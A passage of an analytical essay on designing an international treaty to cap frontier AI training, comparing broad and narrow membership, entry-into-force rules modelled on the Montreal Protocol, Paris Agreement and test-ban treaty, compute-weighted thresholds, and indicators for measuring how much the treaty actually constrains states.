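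Early commitment is also the best argument for having many members instead of a chosen few, because nobody knows which states will matter later. Suppose 30 non-frontier states each have a 10% chance of hosting a major developer within ten years, so that about three of them will. If all 30 join now and half of those that come to host a developer keep their promise, the treaty will restrain 1.5 states on average. If negotiators wait until the three are known, and each has only a 20% chance of joining and complying, it will restrain 0.6 on average. The early treaty restrains more than twice as many states, even though membership makes no difference for about 27 of the 30.

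The result depends on how many states keep the promise when tested. A new industry will press its government to leave the treaty or ignore it, much as it would have pressed it not to join. The IMF evidence on inherited promises gives some reason to hope that states will resist, but they might be much more tempted to protect a national AI champion than to impose currency restrictions.

Strict exit terms would help keep such a state in the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other states could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. But these terms could also discourage ambitious states from joining. The early members would then be mostly states that never expected to build frontier AI, and few of them would ever have to choose between building it and staying in the treaty.

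### Broad consent to inspections and sanctions

Enforcement of an AI treaty could become very intrusive. The MIRI draft would allow members to move from sanctions to cyber operations, and finally to seizing or disabling hardware, even in states that had never joined. If the United States and China did this on their own, other governments might see it as two powers protecting their lead. Those governments would find enforcement easier to accept and assist if most of the world had agreed to the rules beforehand.

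Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between a broad organisation and a small club of aligned states. The club could start sooner, and its members would share sensitive information more readily, but outsiders would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate or to follow them. ICANN, the private non-profit organisation that manages the internet's domain names, has done so effectively, yet many states object that they have too little influence over it.

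Membership alone does not give a state influence. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a country without a seat on the Executive Council could not vote on later changes, so it may feel little responsibility for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten states with the most advanced nuclear technology, but its board also includes other members. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI that would give a voice to states without frontier developers.

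Giving more states a role could make frontier states less willing to take part. Some members might use the organisation to learn technical secrets, which many people believe happened at the IAEA. This is one reason Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of leading companies to their own national regulators. Frontier states would then have less to fear, but other states would have to trust an American regulator's account of American companies.

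It is also easier to support sanctions in principle than to impose them. A government that gave up nothing to join may endorse sanctions in a speech and then refuse to stop buying the sanctioned country's AI products. Broad membership makes sanctions easier to justify, but it does not make any member accept the economic losses of imposing them.

A large membership can even draw attention away from the absence of the frontier states. Supporters of the imagined treaty could truthfully say that 99% of UN members had accepted the cap. If that reassured voters and journalists, the American and Chinese governments would face less pressure to join. The pressure could instead grow if the two governments were embarrassed to be the last ones outside the treaty. Such embarrassment has not yet brought any nuclear-armed state into the nuclear ban.

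International law also distinguishes between how many states join a treaty and which ones. In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice considered when a treaty rule might become customary law, which can bind states that never joined the treaty. It said very widespread and representative participation might be enough, provided it included the states whose interests were specially affected. A cap on frontier training would specially affect the United States and China above all.

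## Entry terms and measures that track the states under constraint

Treaty drafters can apply a similar test to the treaty itself by stating which states must join before it takes effect. If the imagined AI treaty needed only 60 ratifications, it could take effect even if no member state had a large developer. Three existing treaties have entry rules that also depend on which states have joined.

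| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | In force on 1 January 1989 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of greenhouse-gas emissions | In force on 4 November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force |

### Shares of consumption and emissions

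The Montreal Protocol phases out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, as published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the ratifying states had to represent at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption. The European Community's ratification did not count on top of its members' own. The protocol took effect on the earliest date it allowed. By then it had 29 states and the Community as members, with 82% of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

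The official British text of the Montreal Protocol (FCDO, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Epoch AI uses a similar method to estimate where AI chips are, drawing on customs records and domestic production. Governments signed the protocol in 1987 but used figures for 1986, so no state could count for more toward its entry into force by buying more CFCs.

Consumption also mattered after entry. According to a later copy of the treaty, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), members could cancel a planned 50% cut only by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of members' total consumption, so a large group of small consumers could not have cancelled it on their own.

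The Paris Agreement met its membership requirement for taking effect before it met its emissions requirement. On 21 September 2016 it had 60 parties, but they produced only about 47.5% of emissions (United Nations, 2016). *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force* (Harvey, 2016) reports that two weeks later it had 74 parties, which produced 58.82%. The agreement took effect 30 days after that.

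No state could block the Paris Agreement alone. The United States and China together produced almost 40% of emissions, according to an archived overview of the agreement, so the other states could only just have reached the 55% threshold without them.

But an entry rule applies only once. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again, and the agreement has stayed in force throughout. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page now lists 194 parties. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. An AI treaty that depended on the two frontier states would need a separate clause to suspend its limits if one of them left.

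### Forty-four vetoes

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum that negotiated the treaty. The list includes Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru, which have the same power to block the treaty as the United States.

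By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the test ban treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify before it takes effect were not among them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. No required state has ratified since Indonesia in 2012, so Russia's revocation leaves the treaty further from taking effect than it was then.

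The treaty provides for regular conferences to speed up ratification. In a declaration from one of them, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participants regretted that the missing states had made no progress for many years. States may also wait for one another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, once expected China to ratify if the United States did.

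Even without deliberate obstruction, a long list of required ratifiers is risky. If each of 44 states had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, all of them would do so only 41% of the time. An AI treaty that required only the United States and China, each with an 80% chance, would take effect 64% of the time. Adding ten required states with a 95% chance each would reduce that to 38%.

The test ban has nevertheless produced a working system for detecting explosions. The UN Secretary-General called the system proven and able to monitor tests anywhere in real time, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). But inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

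Nuclear tests have also almost stopped. States have carried out more than 2,000 since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty may be part of the reason, though the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before governments agreed on a text.

### Weighing AI members by compute

An entry rule based on compute would have kept the imagined treaty from entering into force. Its 191 members have at most 18% of the world's AI compute by location, far below the share required under either the Montreal or the Paris rule. The United States and China have about 82%, which would meet the required share under either rule. To reach the minimum number of members, nine other states would have to join them under the Montreal rule, or 53 under the Paris rule.

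A two-thirds rule would not require China to join, though, because the United States alone has 72%. China could block entry into force only if the required share were above 90%, the combined share of all other states. But a rule that strict would also keep a treaty between the two frontier states from entering into force unless states with nearly half of the remaining compute joined too.

The required threshold depends on how the treaty assigns compute to states. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and 何, and the location figures.

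| Basis for assigning compute | China's share | China can block entry if the required share is above |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Just over 5% | 95% |
| Location of the chips | About 10% | 90% |
| Access, including cloud services abroad | About 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Number of chips, whatever their power | About 18% | 82% |

The estimates cover slightly different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Even so, the choice of measure would clearly matter to China, whose weight would be greatest under a count of chips.

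The imagined treaty also fails when compute is measured by ownership. Five American companies own 71% of AI compute and Chinese companies own about 5%. The remaining 24% or so includes other American firms, such as CoreWeave and xAI, so companies from the 191 states own less than that. Measuring by ownership instead of location makes a bigger difference for states that host foreign data centres. A site that Microsoft owned in Malaysia would add to Malaysia's weight by location and to America's by ownership.

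All these measures count chips that do not train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of that to serve users. Google and Meta own about another third, but they also use it for advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Nearly all frontier training compute is American or Chinese, and each state's share of it would be a better weight but harder to check.

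Any list of weights would quickly go out of date. Scoop's *Bringing the Paris Agreement into Force* explains that negotiators used the emissions figures available on the day they adopted the agreement. Emissions change slowly, but the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips counted two years before a treaty's entry into force would make up about 9% of the capacity at entry.

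A simpler rule would require ratification by the United States, China, and states that together hold half of the remaining compute. Either country could then delay the treaty, perhaps to extract better terms. This is less of a drawback than it was for the test ban, because a cap on frontier training would achieve little if either stayed out, whereas the test ban could have worked without some of the states it required, such as Peru. Other members could start registers and inspections in the meantime, as the test-ban states did with their monitoring stations.

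### Three ways to divide the duties

An entry rule determines when a treaty's duties begin, but those duties may still have no effect on most members. Drafters can set the same limit for every state, let duties begin when a state reaches a certain capacity, or give different duties to different kinds of state.

A single limit is the easiest to write and to defend as fair, but its effect depends on how low it is set. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP. At the price per operation used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $1,000. A ban at that level would bind almost any state with a university computer science department, so nearly any state's decision to join would be informative. It would also stop a great deal of harmless research.

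Capacity triggers avoid this. The Montreal Protocol used one when it let developing countries delay its limits by ten years only if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. An AI treaty might require only a yearly report from members with little compute, and apply inspections and a cap once they host 100,000 H100-equivalents. That many H100s need about 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each.

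Several non-frontier states could reach that trigger soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totaling almost 24 gigawatts. Companies may never build some of them. But a government with such plans would have something to lose by accepting the trigger, so joining would be better evidence of its intentions.

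Treaty duties have to begin early, because developers can build a frontier data centre in as little as four months. Finke puts the fastest planned gigawatt site at 12 months. If duties began only when a site opened, inspectors would arrive after the state had acquired capabilities it might want to hide. The duties could instead begin when a company orders the chips or applies for a power connection. The treaty would also have to count each developer's chips across borders, or a company could stay below the threshold by keeping 90,000 in each of three countries.

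The third design would give every group of states something to do.

| Group | Possible duty | Evidence that the duty binds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | Cap and license training | A refused licence or a cancelled run |
| States in the chip supply chain | Sell only to registered buyers | A refused order |
| Data-centre hosts | Register clusters and refuse runs above the cap | A customer turned away |
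| User states | Buy AI services only from licensed developers | A cancelled contract |

Under this design, even a user state's membership could reveal something if its government cancelled a contract for a product it wanted. But the design also makes negotiation more complicated. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering all states the same agreement wastes incentives, because compliance is harder for some states than for others, while tailored deals multiply the work of negotiating. Four sets of terms are a compromise between a single agreement for all states and 193 separate ones.

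Some states would dispute the group a treaty placed them in. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but activity on Swiss territory is linked to only one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam are linked to one, and activity on Vietnamese territory to four. A treaty that assigned duties by headquarters would therefore impose far more on Switzerland than one that assigned them by location, and less on Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither link alone shows that a government controls the activity.

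### When demanding terms keep states out

Downs and colleagues suspected that large treaties tend to be shallow. Gilligan shows that this follows if all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states, numbered from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on one limit for a shared sea. If all eleven belong to the treaty, the limit state six prefers can win a majority against any other. If only the first five belong, state three's stricter limit wins, so including the more reluctant states weakens the limit for everyone.

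If each state can have its own limit, easy terms for a reluctant state need not weaken the limits on others. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old policies. In a numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

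| Treaty | Proposer | Each of three similar states | Fifth state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Four states, without the fifth | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Adding the fifth state to the treaty reduces total pollution by a further 37%. The fifth state cuts its own pollution by only a third, but the three similar states value that cut so much that they accept much stricter limits in return.

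Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the model. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because a single refusal would stop the whole treaty. The test ban has the same rule for its 44 states, and nine of them still have not ratified it. Real governments may not mind if a treaty never takes effect, or may hope that the others will restrain themselves anyway.

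The model fits an AI cap less well than it fits pollution, where every source adds to the harm. If the main danger comes from the most capable AI system anywhere, a lenient limit for the United States could undo the benefit of strict limits elsewhere. Neither frontier state is likely to accept a lower cap than its rival, either. The United States and China therefore probably need the same limit, which brings the difficulty Gilligan predicts. The duties of the other 191 states can vary without weakening that limit.

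Evidence from other treaties gives some support for demanding terms. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a statistical study of participation, finds that countries do not appear to avoid treaties that require deeper cooperation, and that offers of assistance attract members. Selection may explain part of this. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov see a trade-off when large groups make a first trade agreement, because members' preferences differ so much. They expect none in follow-up agreements.

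### Four indicators

Observers can measure a treaty's reach in at least four ways, each more informative than the one before and harder to obtain.

The number of members is public and nearly exact. It shows how many governments have accepted the text.

The share of compute covered shows whether the treaty applies where developers could break it. It should include only compute that is subject to one of the treaty's limits. If South Korea accepted inspections of its chip factories but no cap on training, its data centres would not count towards the share covered by the cap.

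The share verified is the part of the world's compute that inspectors have located and whose use they have checked. If a government declares a million chips and allows no inspections, coverage rises but the share verified does not. A high verified share does not prove constraint, for the same reason that high compliance does not.

The fourth indicator, departure from the baseline, turns the added constraint defined earlier into a percentage and applies it to the whole world:

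departure = (b − a) / b

Here b is the worldwide number of runs above the cap each year without the treaty, and a is the number with it. Both totals include non-member states, so a run that moves to one does not count as prevented.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, similarly separates the depth of members' written commitments from the depth visible in their behaviour, which it estimates from how much joint membership increases trade. Trade statistics go back decades for most countries, but for an AI treaty, someone would have to start collecting the records before it began.

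### Recording a baseline

The most direct record would be the developers' own plans. Before negotiators settled on a cap, each large developer could list the runs it planned for the next three years, with the expected compute, start date, budget and chips. To keep the list secret, the developer could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. Inspectors could later check the document against the hash. This would prove when the developer wrote the plan, but not that it meant to carry it out.

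Past trends are a useful check, but they depend on the measure and the period. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Emberson's 3.3-fold figure is for total capacity and includes the surge. Starting from 100, two years of growth give 625 at the lower rate and about 1,090 at the higher. If the actual level were 500, the treaty would seem to have cut compute by 20% using the lower rate, or by 54% using the higher. The members should therefore choose the measure and the period before they see the results.

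Outsiders could not easily work out China's plans. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters because they had too little information about its projects, and they treated their figure for its existing capacity as a lower bound. China would have to supply most of its baseline itself, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe it.

With only two frontier states, researchers would have to make comparisons within each of them, such as comparing the sizes of training runs before and under the treaty. If developers used to do 12 runs a year just below the cap and 10 above it, and under the treaty do 20 below and none above, eight of the large runs probably shrank to fit and two disappeared. A fall in demand for AI would more likely have reduced both groups.

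Spending on running existing models offers another comparison, since a cap on training does not restrict it. If training falls while this spending keeps growing, a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the cap may lead companies to move chips from training to serving users. Capacity triggers would help because duties would begin at different times in different states, so researchers could compare a host that had just reached the trigger with one that was about to.

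### Inflated baselines

Governments and companies would have reasons to exaggerate a state's baseline, since a higher one could get the state a looser limit or more compensation. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some refrigerant factories appear to have produced more of a waste gas so they could be paid to destroy it.

An AI developer could announce runs it did not mean to carry out, rush to train before the treaty began, order chips under contracts it could cancel, or split one project into several planned runs. Basing limits on a past year, as the Montreal Protocol does, would prevent much of this. But a limit based on last year's training would be very strict in an industry growing this fast, so developers would insist that their plans count too.

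Inspectors could give more weight to plans that a company has already committed money to. A non-refundable deposit on chips, a signed power contract or a board-approved budget is better evidence than a press release. Inspectors could also consider how many of its past plans the company carried out. If a developer listed ten runs, but had started only 60% of the runs it planned earlier and had enough chips for five, a baseline of five or six would be more sensible than ten. Publishing a range would be more honest than choosing a single figure.

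### A scorecard for two invented treaties

In this example, American and Chinese developers would exceed a cap 25 times a year without a treaty. A wide treaty has 191 members, and a narrow one has eight: the United States, China and six states with large data centres. The results for one year are as follows.

| Indicator | Wide treaty | Narrow treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members, as a share of UN members | 99% | 4% |
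| Share of compute covered | 18% | 90% |
| Share of compute verified | 6% | 60% |
| Runs above the cap worldwide | 25 | 6 |
| Departure from the baseline | 0% | 76% |

All 191 members of the wide treaty complied. One turned away an American developer, which then did the run in Texas, so the world total did not change. In the narrow treaty, American developers broke the cap four times and moved two other runs to a non-member state. One of the eight members failed to enforce the cap, so the compliance rate was only 88%, but the treaty prevented 19 runs.

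Averaging the four percentages would be a mistake. The wide treaty would score 31 out of 100, mostly because of its membership, even though it would prevent nothing. Listing the percentages side by side is more useful because readers can see that 99% of states have only 18% of the compute.

The baseline of 25 runs is an estimate, so the scorecard should show how the results change with it. If inspectors had believed inflated plans for 30 runs, the wide treaty would seem to have prevented five and the narrow one 24. With a cautious baseline of 20, the figures would be minus five and 14. An error of five runs can make a useless treaty look mildly effective, but here the narrow treaty prevents more runs under all three baselines.

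The wide treaty's score can still improve. Suppose a few years later a company in a member state plans a run above the cap and the government stops it, while American and Chinese developers carry on as before. The baseline rises to 26 runs and 25 take place, so the departure goes from zero to about 4%, while the number of members stays at 191.
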